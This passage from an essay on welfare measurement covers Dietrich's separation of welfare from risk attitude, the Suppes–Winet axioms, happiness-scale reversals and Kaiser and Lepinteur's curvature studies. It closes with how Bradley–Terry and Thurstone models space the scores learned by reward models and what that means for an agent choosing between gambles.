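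Fleurbaey and Mongin take Sen's demand literally. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare. Welfare has its own scale and shares with vNM utility only the order of outcomes for each person. They then assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while obeying Harsanyi's conditions, which are the vNM axioms and the Pareto condition. They prove that if people's possible welfare levels vary enough, welfare must be a positive affine transformation of vNM utility.

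The two people with square-root utilities illustrate the proof. The utilitarian prefers giving them welfare levels of 100 and 0, or 0 and 100, to giving them 25 each. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must follow some weighted sum b₁√w₁ + b₂√w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are their welfare levels. The first preference requires 10b₁ > 5b₁ + 5b₂, so b₁ > b₂. The second requires b₂ > b₁. So if the utilitarian can meet Harsanyi's conditions, these people can't have square-root utilities.

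The argument can also be run in reverse. Someone convinced that people dislike risk in welfare will conclude that a classical utilitarian cannot meet all of Harsanyi's conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that rejecting the vNM axioms or the Pareto condition for social choices under risk is a serious option. Greaves objects that their independent welfare numbers have no interpretation unless "welfare" already has a definite meaning. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) identifies one assumption as crucial, that the ethical attitude to risk must exactly match the individual's. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to distinguish vNM utility from the scale that Franz Alt derived from comparisons between changes.

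### Dietrich's measure of welfare

Sen's side long lacked an alternative measure that needed no more data than Harsanyi's. Dietrich (2026) offers one in *Welfare vs. Utility*. It uses only a person's ranking of lotteries, which yields a vNM utility U as usual. Dietrich treats U as the result of both welfare, W, and the person's attitude to "intrinsic risk", which is risk in welfare rather than in money or other goods. Dietrich then uses three working hypotheses to separate the two.

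| Hypothesis | What it requires | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant intrinsic risk attitude (CIRA) | Adding the same welfare to every prize of a gamble adds that amount to the sure welfare that is equally good | The form of the curve linking U and W |
| Full range | For every welfare level, however high or low, some situation provides it | The person's attitude to intrinsic risk |
| Normalisation | At a reference point, such as the poverty line, welfare is 0 and its slope is 1 | The zero and the unit |

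Under CIRA, if an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for sure, then an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as 2.4. Apart from a straight line, only an exponential curve has this property:

U = (e^(ρW) − 1)/ρ, which rearranges to W = log(ρU + 1)/ρ.

Adding a constant d to every welfare level multiplies each term e^(ρW), and therefore their average, by e^(ρd), so the equivalent sure welfare rises by exactly d. The number ρ represents the attitude to intrinsic risk and is negative for someone averse to it and positive for someone who likes it. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes W = U, so Bernoulli's hypothesis is a special case.

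CIRA alone does not determine ρ, but CIRA and full range together do. If ρ is negative, U approaches a ceiling of −1/ρ as welfare grows without limit, so an analyst who knows the ceiling can calculate ρ. By the same reasoning, ρ is positive if U has a floor but no ceiling. If U has neither, ρ is zero.

Take someone whose utility for wealth is U = 1 − 1/x, where x is wealth as a multiple of the reference level. The ceiling is 1, so ρ = −1 and W = log x. Economists measure aversion to risk in money by the curvature U″/U′, which here is −2/x. Dietrich proves that this curvature always splits into two parts:

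U″/U′ = W″/W′ + W′ρ.

In the example both parts equal −1/x, so half of the person's caution about money comes from the diminishing benefit of extra wealth and half from aversion to risk in welfare. The split doesn't depend on CIRA, because the equation still holds if ρ varies with welfare. *What's in a u?* (Alaoui and Penta, 2025) also finds that attitudes to risk in expected utility theory depend on an attitude to "pure risk" as well as on the marginal utility of money.

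Dietrich's measure changes what Harsanyi's theorem supports. If everyone is equally averse to intrinsic risk, each person's utility rises more and more slowly with their welfare. Adding up utilities then gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, which is prioritarianism, not utilitarianism. A utilitarian who adds up welfare instead has to give up one of Harsanyi's conditions. The square-root pair can illustrate this, although they don't satisfy CIRA. Suppose a coin toss decides which of them gets a welfare of 100, while the other gets 0. Each would rather have 30 for sure, but the toss gives a total welfare of 100 instead of 60.

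- *Ex-post* utilitarianism maximises expected total welfare. It chooses the coin toss, which always yields a total of 100, over the 60 from giving both people 30. This breaks the Pareto principle, since both people prefer the 30.
- *Ex-ante* utilitarianism adds up the sure welfare that each person finds as good as their gamble. The coin toss is then worth 25 + 25 = 50, so the 30 each wins. But both possible results of the toss have a total of 100, and a mixture of two equally good outcomes has become worse than either of them, which breaks the independence axiom.

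Dietrich finds the choice between them hard and proposes a further rule, risk-impartial utilitarianism. It takes the average person's attitude to intrinsic risk and applies it to society's total welfare. In this example the total is certain to be 100, so the rule would also choose the coin toss against both people's wishes.

### How much the hypotheses carry

Full range does a surprising amount of work. Without it, the person with utility 1 − 1/x could have any ρ from −1 to 0, and each value gives a different welfare function that satisfies the other two hypotheses. Compare what they imply about the first doubling of wealth, from 1 to 2, and the second, from 2 to 4:

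| ρ | Welfare | First doubling's gain divided by the second's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bernoulli) | 1 − 1/x | 2 |
| −½ | 2 log(2x/(x + 1)) | 1.58 |
| −1 (full range) | log x | 1 |

So how two ordinary gains compare depends on whether we assume welfare has an upper limit. Dietrich notes that ρ depends on the whole range of the utility function, whereas the usual measure of risk aversion depends on its local curvature. Nobody observes choices over that whole range. Imagine a second person who makes the same choices at every level of wealth anyone has had, but whose utility eventually rises slowly without limit. For this person, ρ is 0 and welfare equals utility. We could not distinguish the two people from any finite set of choices, but the method assigns them different welfare distances at everyday levels of wealth.

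The same feature explains a result that Dietrich presents as an advantage. Economists often model people as having constant relative risk aversion, meaning their attitude to gambling a given percentage of their wealth stays the same as they get richer. Dietrich's measure gives all such people a logarithmic welfare function, however cautious they are. This removes a disputed number from the measurement of welfare. But the logarithm comes from the hypotheses, since data on each person's caution do not affect it.

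Dietrich's argument for full range starts with an improvement in someone's situation and keeps adding improvements of equal size, so that welfare must eventually pass any limit. This works if another such step is always possible, but not if there is a best or worst possible life.

CIRA has better support. Dietrich defends it as the idea that caution about gaining or losing welfare is a stable trait of character. He derives it from the principles that people evaluate gambles by the changes in welfare they might bring and that their ranking of final results doesn't depend on where they start. CIRA is also far more believable than the corresponding claim about money, which implies that if an even chance of owning nothing or $10,000 is as good as owning $2,000, then an even chance of owning $100,000 or $110,000 is only as good as owning $102,000.

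Still, people could easily violate CIRA, as the person with square-root utility does. Adding 100 to both prizes in their original gamble gives an even chance of 200 or 100, which they find as good as about 146 for sure, whereas CIRA requires 125. Dietrich's method would mistake the logarithm of this person's welfare for the welfare itself. It would treat a rise from 25 to 50 as equal to a rise from 50 to 100, and it could give outcome C no finite value. Dietrich also provides a variant in which the attitude to ratios of welfare is constant. This variant fits the person's true welfare, but it fits the square or any other positive power of that welfare equally well. The choice between them would depend entirely on the level and slope that the analyst assumes at the reference point.

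Dietrich calls the paper a proof of concept, and it succeeds as one. It shows that a ranking of lotteries gives no special support to Bernoulli's hypothesis, because other hypotheses turn the same ranking into a different cardinal scale. It is less convincing as a way to find out anyone's actual welfare. Another problem, which affects vNM utility just as much, is that choices reveal people's preferences, and people may prefer things for the sake of others or out of temptation. Dietrich notes that the ranking is safer to read as a ranking of welfare if it comes from judgments about what is better for the person.

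### Acting for someone else

Suppose an agent must choose for the person with square-root utility between a sure welfare of 30 and an even chance of 100 or 0. The gamble has the higher expected welfare, 50 against 30. The person would choose the sure 30, since √30 is about 5.5 and the gamble's expected utility is 5. Maximizing expected welfare and following the person's preference conflict whenever the sure welfare is between 25 and 50. This conflict could not arise if Bernoulli's hypothesis were true.

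One reason to follow the person's own preferences is that they have to live with the result, and how much risk to take with their life seems like their own business. The case for expected welfare is stronger when an agent makes the same choice for many people whose risks are independent. If a million people took the gamble, their average welfare would almost certainly be close to 50, which is much better than 30. But about half of them would end up with 0 because the agent took a risk that all of them would have refused.

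An agent acting for others may need to be more cautious than they are. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* suggests that people acting for society should take more care than they do with their own affairs, which is a reason to reject the assumption that would make the two scales coincide.

The agent's designers, or whoever instructs them, have to decide which rule is right, because more data on people's choices between gambles can't show this. They may decide without noticing, through their choice of training data. An agent that averages scores built from standard gambles follows people's own preferences, because those scores already contain people's aversion to risk. If the scores measure welfare directly, averaging them overrides any such aversion. Designers who don't know which kind of score they have could also count the aversion twice. If they took the square root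 of this person's utilities to make the agent more careful, the agent would value the even chance of 100 or 0 at a sure welfare of 6.25, when the person values it at 25.

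## Can people report how much better one outcome is than another?

Choices between gambles reveal welfare only through a person's attitude to risk, so some questions leave gambles out and ask directly how much better one outcome is than another. A questioner might ask whether the step from C to B is a bigger improvement than the step from B to A, or ask for a rating from 0 to 10. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists had effectively given up on measuring feelings, and their interest started to return only in the 1970s. Psychologists kept asking people about their feelings, and argued about whether the answers measure anything.

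### Judging one gap against another

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, worked out what judgments about gaps would have to look like to yield an interval scale. In their setup a person ranks outcomes from worse to better, and also ranks the gaps between outcomes by size, ignoring direction. Several of their eleven axioms only require both rankings to be complete and free of cycles. The most useful one to test concerns adjacent gaps. Let y lie between x and z, let w lie between u and v, and write xy for the size of the gap between x and y. Then

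if xy ≤ uw and yz ≤ wv, then xz ≤ uv.

Suppose someone thinks that moving from a bad job to a decent one is a smaller gain than moving from a bad flat to a decent one, and that moving from a decent job to a good one is a smaller gain than moving from a decent flat to a good one. Under the axiom, moving from a bad job to a good one then can't be a larger gain than moving from a bad flat to a good one. If they think it is, no scores fit their answers, because two smaller gains can't add up to a larger total. An experimenter can check this before assigning any numbers.

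Other axioms require that any two outcomes have a midpoint and that enough copies of any small gap eventually span a larger one. Suppes and Winet prove that if all eleven axioms hold, there is a score s for which |s(x) − s(y)| ≤ |s(z) − s(w)| exactly when the person judges the gap between x and y to be no larger than the gap between z and w. These judgments determine s except for its zero and unit.

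Comparing the sizes of the steps between outcomes gives information that a ranking doesn't. In the earlier example, squaring the scores made the step from C to B smaller than the step from B to A, so a person who says that the step from C to B is larger has ruled out the squared scores. That answer is also enough for an agent that maximises expected welfare to choose B for certain over an even chance of A or C. Comparisons with midpoints locate B more precisely. If M is halfway between C and A, and B is better than M, then B is more than 50% of the way from C to A. If N is halfway between M and A, and B is worse than N, then B is less than 75% of the way. If B is also worse than the midpoint of M and N, it lies between 50% and 62.5%, and each further midpoint halves the remaining range.

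It is less obvious how to obtain such judgments from behaviour. Suppes and Winet describe an experiment with a housewife who owns none of six household appliances of similar price. She receives a toaster and a waxer, and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, the gap between waffle iron and toaster is presumably at least as large as the gap between blender and waxer:

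s(waffle iron) − s(toaster) ≥ s(blender) − s(waxer).

But the same inequality rearranges to

s(waffle iron) + s(waxer) ≥ s(toaster) + s(blender),

which describes a plain preference between two pairs of appliances. If a blender is more useful to someone who also owns a waffle iron, because it mixes the batter, the values of the pairs are not sums and the trades no longer reveal the gaps. Suppes and Winet note that this problem plays the same part here as a taste for gambling plays in the probabilistic method. They also thought that welfare economists had good reason to use introspection, and could just ask people.

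### Trade-offs between attributes

Another approach, additive conjoint measurement, tests whether the values of separate attributes add up. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* attributes it to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960 and to the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey in 1964. The person ranks outcomes that combine two attributes, such as health and income, and never has to compare the gaps between outcomes. The trade-offs in the ranking show which steps are equal. If an improvement from poor to fair health exactly makes up for a fall in income from $40,000 to $30,000, and an improvement from fair to good health makes up for the same fall, then the two improvements in health are equal in value.

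This works only if the two attributes contribute separately. One requirement is that better health is an improvement at every level of income. A stronger one, double cancellation, is the usual test. For health levels a, b and c and incomes x, y and z, it requires that

if (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) is at least as good as (c, x).

If each combination is worth the sum of its parts, the two premises are a + y ≥ b + x and b + z ≥ c + y. Adding them and cancelling b and y leaves a + z ≥ c + x. So a ranking that breaks the rule can't come from any sum, whatever values the levels are given.

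Passing the test doesn't settle how the contributions combine into overall welfare. Luce and Narens (1983) point out that classical physics represents such structures by products (mass, for example, is density times volume), and that taking logarithms gives an equally satisfactory sum. The order of the combinations is the same either way. Suppose health has three levels that contribute 0, 1 and 2, and so does income. If welfare is the sum, the worst, middle and best combinations score 0, 2 and 4, and the middle one is halfway up. If welfare is 2 raised to the power of that sum, they score 1, 4 and 16, and the middle one is only 20% of the way up. Both versions imply the same trade-offs between health and income, but very different choices between gambles.

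Judgments about gaps have a similar weakness. If someone is asked about differences in welfare but compares ratios instead, their answers will still satisfy all of Suppes and Winet's axioms, and the analyst will recover the logarithm of their welfare. People seem to do something very similar when they judge sounds and lights.

### Two scales for the same sensations

The physiologist Ernst Weber found that the smallest change people notice in a stimulus is roughly a fixed proportion of its starting size. Fechner built a scale of sensation on this finding by treating every just noticeable difference as an equal step. If people can just tell apart weights that differ by 2%, there are 35 noticeable steps from 100 to 200 grams and another 35 from 200 to 400 grams. Sensation on this scale therefore grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. The experiments show which weights people can tell apart,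 but Fechner assumed that each noticeable step feels equally large.

Stevens rejected Fechner's unit and asked people for numbers instead. In magnitude estimation, a listener might hear a standard tone labeled 10 and then number other tones in proportion to their loudness, so a tone that sounds twice as loud gets 20. The answers followed power laws, in which equal ratios of physical intensity produce equal ratios of sensation. For loudness, each extra ten decibels roughly doubles the number.

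On Fechner's scale, a 50-decibel tone lies halfway between tones of 40 and 60 decibels, because the decibel is a logarithmic unit. In magnitude estimation, the three tones get values of about 1, 2 and 4, so the middle tone lies only a third of the way up. Another method, also used in surveys, is to have people sort stimuli into numbered categories, say from 1 to 7. In 1957 Stevens and Eugene Galanter compared these category ratings with magnitude estimates for a dozen kinds of stimuli. For loudness, brightness and most other qualities that vary in amount, the ratings formed a curve that flattened towards the top when plotted against the estimates. The two methods therefore put the stimuli in the same order but spaced them differently.

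Stevens trusted the magnitude estimates and thought the category ratings were distorted. The psychologist Warren Torgerson suggested in 1961 that people perceive only one relation between two sensations, and report it as a difference or a ratio depending on the instructions. If so, the experiment cannot show which scale is right. The same could be true when people say how much better one outcome is than another. One way to check would be to ask people to judge both differences and ratios of welfare. If they understand both questions, their two sets of judgments should order the pairs differently.

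The psychologist Joel Michell has a more basic complaint, that psychologists usually assume the attributes they measure have additive structure and seldom test this. An online textbook chapter, *Measurement Theory*, describes Michell as one of several critics who doubt that standard practice can show psychological attributes to be quantitative, and who think conjoint measurement would provide a stronger foundation. Suppes and Winet quote Samuelson's similar complaint that statisticians in economics assumed from the start that the utilities of different goods were independent, and so never tested the assumption.

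Michell's objection seems right about the burden of proof, but it gives no reason to think that welfare lacks additive structure. Additive structure is also hard to test, because people answer inconsistently from one day to the next. Even someone whose welfare is perfectly quantitative will sometimes violate double cancellation, so an experimenter needs a theory of these errors before counting a violation as evidence against additive structure.

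### Bond and Lang's reversals

Most data on how good people's lives are come from category ratings. Surveys ask a question such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" and researchers average the numbers people give. Averaging treats the reporting function, the curve that relates how people feel to the number they give, as a straight line. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that without this kind of assumption the data can't even show which of two groups is happier on average.

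A made-up example with three answers shows how this can happen:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Mean if coded 1, 2, 3 | Mean if coded 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Group Y | 25% | 45% | 30% | 2.05 | 2.80 |

With equal steps Y is happier. If the lower step is twice the upper one, X is happier. Y has 20 percentage points more people in the top category but 15 points fewer above the bottom one, so

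mean of Y − mean of X = 0.20 × upper step − 0.15 × lower step,

and the ranking flips once the lower step exceeds 4/3 of the upper one. This is the earlier climb formula with shares of people in place of probabilities, so no spacing could reverse the result if one group dominated the other.

Economists often use a more elaborate model, the ordered probit, which assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and that people change their answer when their happiness crosses a threshold. Bond and Lang show that this model still can't establish which of two groups is happier on average unless their variances are exactly equal. Suppose one group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Replace every person's happiness h with eʰ. Everyone keeps the same rank and, if the thresholds are moved to match, gives the same answer.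 But the mean of eʰ is e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of h. That comes to 2.72 for the first group and 4.60 for the second, so the second group is now happier on average. Stretching the top of the scale raises the average of the more spread-out group relative to the other, and stretching the bottom lowers it.

Bond and Lang report that plausible transformations reverse the standard results in nine areas of happiness research. These include the U-shaped relation between happiness and age, comparisons between countries, and the effects of marriage, children and disability. The full list is in a companion paper of empirical results, also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*.

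Another of the nine is the Easterlin paradox, the claim that economic growth does not make a country happier in the long run. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) reanalyses the American data for 1973 to 2006. For each one-unit rise in log income per head, the share of people who were "very happy" fell by about 5.4 percentage points, and the share who were "not too happy" fell by about 2.5. If the steps between answers are equal, average happiness fell slightly. It rose instead if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". But even when Kaiser and Vendrik shrank the upper step to nothing, the rise was not statistically significant. Bond and Lang obtain significant reversals here, mainly because their method also lets happiness vary among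 people who give the same answer, which Kaiser and Vendrik consider highly speculative.

Kaiser and Vendrik also explain that a reversal is possible because growth seems to have had opposite effects at the two ends of the scale, moving some people up from the bottom category and others down from the top one.

### How people space the numbers from 0 to 10

Bond and Lang show that reversals are possible, but whether they are a concern depends on how curved the reporting function is. To find out, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, first define a measure of curvature, C. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between adjacent answers, divided by the largest value that standard deviation could have. C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. On a three-point scale, the reversal in the made-up example requires a C of 0.14,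 and the reversal in the Easterlin data requires 0.36.

In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Each person then saw a line with a slider for each possible answer. The two ends were fixed, and participants had to space the other sliders to show how they had understood the gaps between answers. These started at random positions to avoid suggesting a particular spacing. Participants first had to reproduce a deliberately uneven layout to show that they understood the task, and they had to spend at least a minute on it. Kaiser and Lepinteur adjusted for people who hadn't bothered to move the sliders far enough, and counted as linear those who came close to equal gaps and confirmed that they meant them to be equal. They estimate an average C of 0.174, with a 95% interval from 0.161 to 0.187.

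About 36% of the respondents wanted equal gaps. Another third or so had a C below 0.2, and a small minority had one above 0.5. Personal characteristics explained less than 6% of the variation, although people with more education used the scale slightly more evenly.

Sliders left in random positions have an average C of about 0.3, so 0.174 is clearly, though not overwhelmingly, closer to even spacing than chance would produce. Some of the remaining unevenness probably reflects clumsy placement. The task also cannot test part of what Michell wants tested, because distances along a line always add up. A respondent whose judgments of adjacent gaps did not add up could not show it.

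Other methods produced similar or smaller numbers. Kaiser and Lepinteur told a random subset of respondents to treat the scale as linear and compared their answers with everyone else's, which gave a C of 0.12. Correa Mackliff's survey, which asked people to state the size of each gap separately, also gave 0.12.

In 2008 the economist Andrew Oswald proposed studying the reporting function where the true quantity is known. People rated how tall they were on a scale and then stated their height, and the relationship was close to a straight line. When Kaiser and Lepinteur repeated the test on two samples, the average heights of people who gave each answer implied a C of about 0.14. For weight, the figures were 0.17 and 0.24. These tests don't rely on introspection about gaps, but they help with welfare only if people treat a satisfaction scale as they treat a height scale. They may not, because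 height has a public unit and everyone can see how tall other people are. There is indirect evidence for satisfaction itself. Kaiser and Oswald found in 2022 that people's ratings of their jobs, homes and health predict in a nearly linear way whether they later leave.

None of this shows that people share one reporting function. Bond and Lang's tests for a common function consistently reject it. In a 2016 draft, they rejected the joint assumption that disabled and non-disabled people use the same function and that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, so that rejection could be due to the bell-curve assumption alone. The slider task can't show whether people share a function because it fixes both ends of the line, so two people with equally spaced sliders may still mean very different things by 10.

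Kaiser and Lepinteur found that both the amount and the shape of uneven spacing were mostly idiosyncratic. Many of these irregularities should therefore cancel out when survey researchers average over thousands of people, and the group's curve may be straighter than 0.174 suggests. An agent acting for one person can't average them out, and C was above 0.2 for nearly a third of the respondents.

### Robust signs and fragile ratios

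Kaiser and Lepinteur collected studies of life satisfaction and happiness published in leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025. They managed to reproduce 73 papers, which contained 1,610 regressions and 28,522 estimated effects. For each effect, they searched for a way to renumber the answers that would reverse its sign while keeping the numbers as close as possible to evenly spaced.

| Kind of estimate | Purely ordinal reading | C of about 0.15 to 0.20 |
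|---|---|---|
| All effects: sign can reverse | About 60% | About 25% |
| Main effects significant at the 5% level: significance can disappear | 24% | 15% |
| Main effects not significant: significance can appear | 60% | 30% |

The 25% figure overstates the problem for the findings that people cite. More than four fifths of the effects belong to background variables that the papers never printed, and many of those were already close to zero. Plausible curvature almost never reversed the sign of main effects that were significant at the 5% level. Signs from natural experiments were also more robust than those from other designs. Statistical significance was less robust than sign. About 85% of main effects with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance under plausible curvature, while 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed under 0.05 whatever the spacing. Using other measures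 of curvature raised the share of reversible signs only from 25% to 28% or 30%.

If survey answers are treated as purely ordinal, about 41% of wellbeing results in the top five economics journals can change sign. Results based on other survey questions are at least as vulnerable, with shares of 44% for political preferences, 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust.

The relative sizes of effects are much less secure. Suppose that losing a job lowers the share of people who are at least "pretty happy" by 12 percentage points and the share who are "very happy" by 4, while a pay rise increases those shares by 2 and 4 points. If the step up to "pretty happy" is as large as the step from there to "very happy", the job loss does 16/6, or about 2.7, times as much harm as the pay rise does good. If the lower step is twice the upper one, the ratio is 28/8 = 3.5. If the upper step is twice the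 lower one, it is 20/10 = 2. The job loss is bad and the pay rise is good under any spacing, but the ratio could be anything between 1 and 6, because the job loss mostly moves people near the bottom of the scale and the pay rise has more effect near the top.

Nine of the reproduced papers estimate the effects of both unemployment and household income. Averaging over these papers, Kaiser and Lepinteur find that the effect of unemployment could be 1 to 10 times that of a one-unit rise in log income, with the opposite sign. If the curvature is limited to plausible values, the range is still 2 to 5. Economists use these ratios to put a price on changes in wellbeing, and converting them to money magnifies the uncertainty because the conversion is exponential. With a ratio of 2, making up for unemployment would take extra income of about 6 times what the person already has. With a ratio of 5, it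 would take about 147 times, which is absurd as a policy figure.

The range is narrower in a single large dataset, the American Gallup surveys of 1.2 million respondents. The ratio there is 1.65 if the steps are equal, and between 1.49 and 1.91 if C can be as high as 0.2. At the median income of $54,000, Kaiser and Lepinteur convert these ratios into compensation of about $226,000 a year (range $186,000 to $312,000). In the same data, unemployment reduces reported wellbeing however the steps are spaced.

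### What curvature does to a gamble

A choice between B for certain and a gamble on A or C also depends on a ratio, the distance from C to B divided by the distance from C to A. The stability of signs is therefore reassuring for an agent ranking sure outcomes, but choices involving gambles depend on the ratios, which are less stable.

Suppose the earlier scores of 10, 6 and 0 were one person's answers on a life-satisfaction scale. Squaring an 11-point scale gives a C of 0.19, which is within the range that Kaiser and Lepinteur treat as plausible. But squaring the scores made the agent choose the even chance of A or C instead of B. This much curvature can therefore easily reverse a choice between lotteries, even though it almost never reverses a significant finding about what makes people happier.

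Some spacings with a C of 0.2 move B further than squaring does. The one that raises B most puts it 89% of the way up, by making the six gaps below B equal to one another and about 5.6 times as large as each of the four gaps above it. The one that lowers B most puts it at 31%. If the chance of A is below 0.31 or above 0.89, all spacings with a C of at most 0.2 lead to the same choice. Between those values, a report of 6 out of 10 does not settle the choice. Most of these spacings are probably wrong for any given person, but the slider experiment could not determine the shape of the reporting function, so it gives little help in choosing among them.

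The person can help narrow this down, though, by comparing the gaps between outcomes. If they judge that going from 0 to 6 would improve their life more than going from 6 to 10, then B is more than halfway up in welfare, which rules out squaring. A rating and a comparison of gaps together give more information than the rating alone, if the person's comparisons are consistent enough to pass Suppes and Winet's test.

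## Where does the spacing in a score learned from comparisons come from?

Most learned scores come from simpler judgments than ratings or comparisons of gaps. An annotator sees two items and picks the better one. A single pick doesn't show how far apart the two items are, but people don't always agree on which is better, and the same person may choose differently on another day. The standard models infer distance from this variation, placing two items close together when the picks are split nearly evenly and far apart when almost all go to the same item.

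### From disagreement to distance

Suppose each item has a fixed score s, and a judge perceives that score plus an error e. The judge picks A over B when s(A) + e(A) is greater than s(B) + e(B), which is the same as e(B) − e(A) being less than s(A) − s(B). So

P(A beats B) = F(s(A) − s(B)),

where F(t) is the probability that the difference between the two errors is below t. F is the link function, the curve that turns a gap in scores into a probability of winning. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone assumed in 1927 that the errors are normally distributed, which makes F the cumulative normal curve. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve instead:

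P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains that this follows if the errors are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same spread.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed picks most probable. If the picks are independent, their joint probability is the product of F(s(winner) − s(loser)) over all comparisons. Taking the logarithm and reversing its sign gives the training loss:

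loss = −Σ log F(s(winner) − s(loser)).

In a reward model, a neural network computes s from the text of a prompt and a response. Training adjusts the network to lower this sum, and F is usually the logistic function.

If A beats B in a share p of their comparisons and the gap between their scores is d, the average loss for the pair is −p log F(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − F(d)). The loss is lowest when F(d) = p, so for the logistic curve the best gap is log(p/(1 − p)).

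The amount of noise sets the unit of the scores. If the errors and all the gaps between scores double, every probability stays the same, so we can infer gaps from comparisons only as multiples of the noise. Modellers usually fix the noise at a standard size, which leaves only the zero point arbitrary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, therefore describe the scores as identifiable up to an additive constant.

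The choice of unit is harmless if every comparison is equally noisy. But suppose the steps from C to B and from B to A are truly the same size, and people find A hard to judge. The noise might then have a standard deviation of 1 when they compare A with B, and ½ when they compare B with C. A model that assumes equal noise will make the lower step twice as large as the upper one, and so put B two thirds of the way from C to A instead of halfway.

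### One set of judgments, two decisions

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time. The two models fit these frequencies perfectly but space the outcomes differently:

| | Bradley–Terry (logistic) | Thurstone (normal) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Gap between B and C | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| B's position on the way from C to A | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Predicted share of wins for A over C | 99.66% | 99.87% |

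The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model approaches 1 more slowly than the normal curve in Thurstone's, so a 99% win rate implies a relatively larger gap between scores. An agent that averages Bradley–Terry scores is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.81 and C otherwise. For an agent that averages Thurstone scores, that probability is 0.78. If the gamble offers a 0.79 chance of A, the Bradley–Terry agent takes B and the Thurstone agent takes the gamble.

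The two curves give more different results as the judgments become more one-sided. If B beat C 9,999 times in 10,000, B's positions under the two curves would be 0.89 and 0.85. The choice of curve therefore matters most for catastrophic outcomes, which nearly everyone ranks last.

Comparing A with C directly could tell the models apart, but it would take many comparisons. In 5,000 comparisons, C should win about 17 times if the logistic curve is right and about 7 times if the normal curve is right. Close comparisons alone don't help much. If X beats Y 75% of the time and Y beats Z 75% of the time, X should beat Z 90% of the time under the logistic curve and 91% under the normal curve.

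A more efficient approach would be to build a ladder of further items below B, each of which loses to the one above it 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C is about 4.2 steps below B, so the fourth item down should beat C 55% of the time. Under the Thurstone model, C is only about 3.4 steps down, so the same item should beat C 36% of the time. A few hundred comparisons would show the difference, provided each item's loss rate is close to 75%.

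### Adding noise or multiplying it

Even if the ladder picked out the logistic curve, it would not settle which numbers an agent should average. Ernst Zermelo, who introduced the model in 1929, gave each player a positive "playing strength" and set a player's chance of winning equal to their share of the two players' combined strength. In the example, strengths of 297, 99 and 1 for A, B and C give the right frequencies, since 297/(297 + 99) = 75% and 99/(99 + 1) = 99%. The Bradley–Terry scores are the logarithms of these strengths. B is 33% of the way from C to A in strength but 81% of the way in score. An agent that averaged strengths would therefore accept the gamble at any chance of A above 33%.

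Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, identifies where spacing enters such models. In economists' random utility theory, the value of each option varies between occasions, and the person picks whichever has the highest value at the time. Squaring all the values, if they are positive, changes none of the picks, so utility in this theory is purely ordinal. Spacing begins to matter when the modeller writes each value as a fixed score plus an independent error. Then only positive affine transformations applied to scores and errors together preserve the model's form.

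Batley does not object to this as a working device, as long as the results are treated only as an ordering. But an agent that averages the scores also uses the spacing between them, and so assumes that noise is added to welfare and has the same size at every level. If noise instead multiplied welfare by a random factor, so that judgments of better outcomes had larger errors, the strengths rather than the scores would be the welfare levels, and the comparisons would be exactly the same.

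### When frequencies fix a scale

The ladder uses only the assumption that equal win rates mean equal gaps, and does not need the curve at all. Debreu worked out when this is possible in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, a paper from 1958. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, restate the result. Let P(a, b) be the probability that someone picks a over b. They assume that the person always picks one of the two and that no pick is completely certain. Debreu's conditions are these:

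| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Quadruple condition | If P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d) |
| No gaps in the options | If b beats a with probability at least q, and c beats a with probability at most q, then some option beats a with probability exactly q |
| Continuity | P(x, z) depends continuously on P(x, y) and P(y, z) |

If all three hold, there is a scale u such that

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d),

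and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. The quadruple condition does most of the work. If win rates reflect gaps, its premise means that u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d). Moving b and c to opposite sides gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), which is its conclusion.

How tightly comparisons pin down the spacing also depends on how many options people compare. With only A, B and C, we can tell that the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A, because 99% exceeds 75%. Without a known curve, B could then be anywhere between the midpoint and A. Each further item that people compare with these three can narrow that range.

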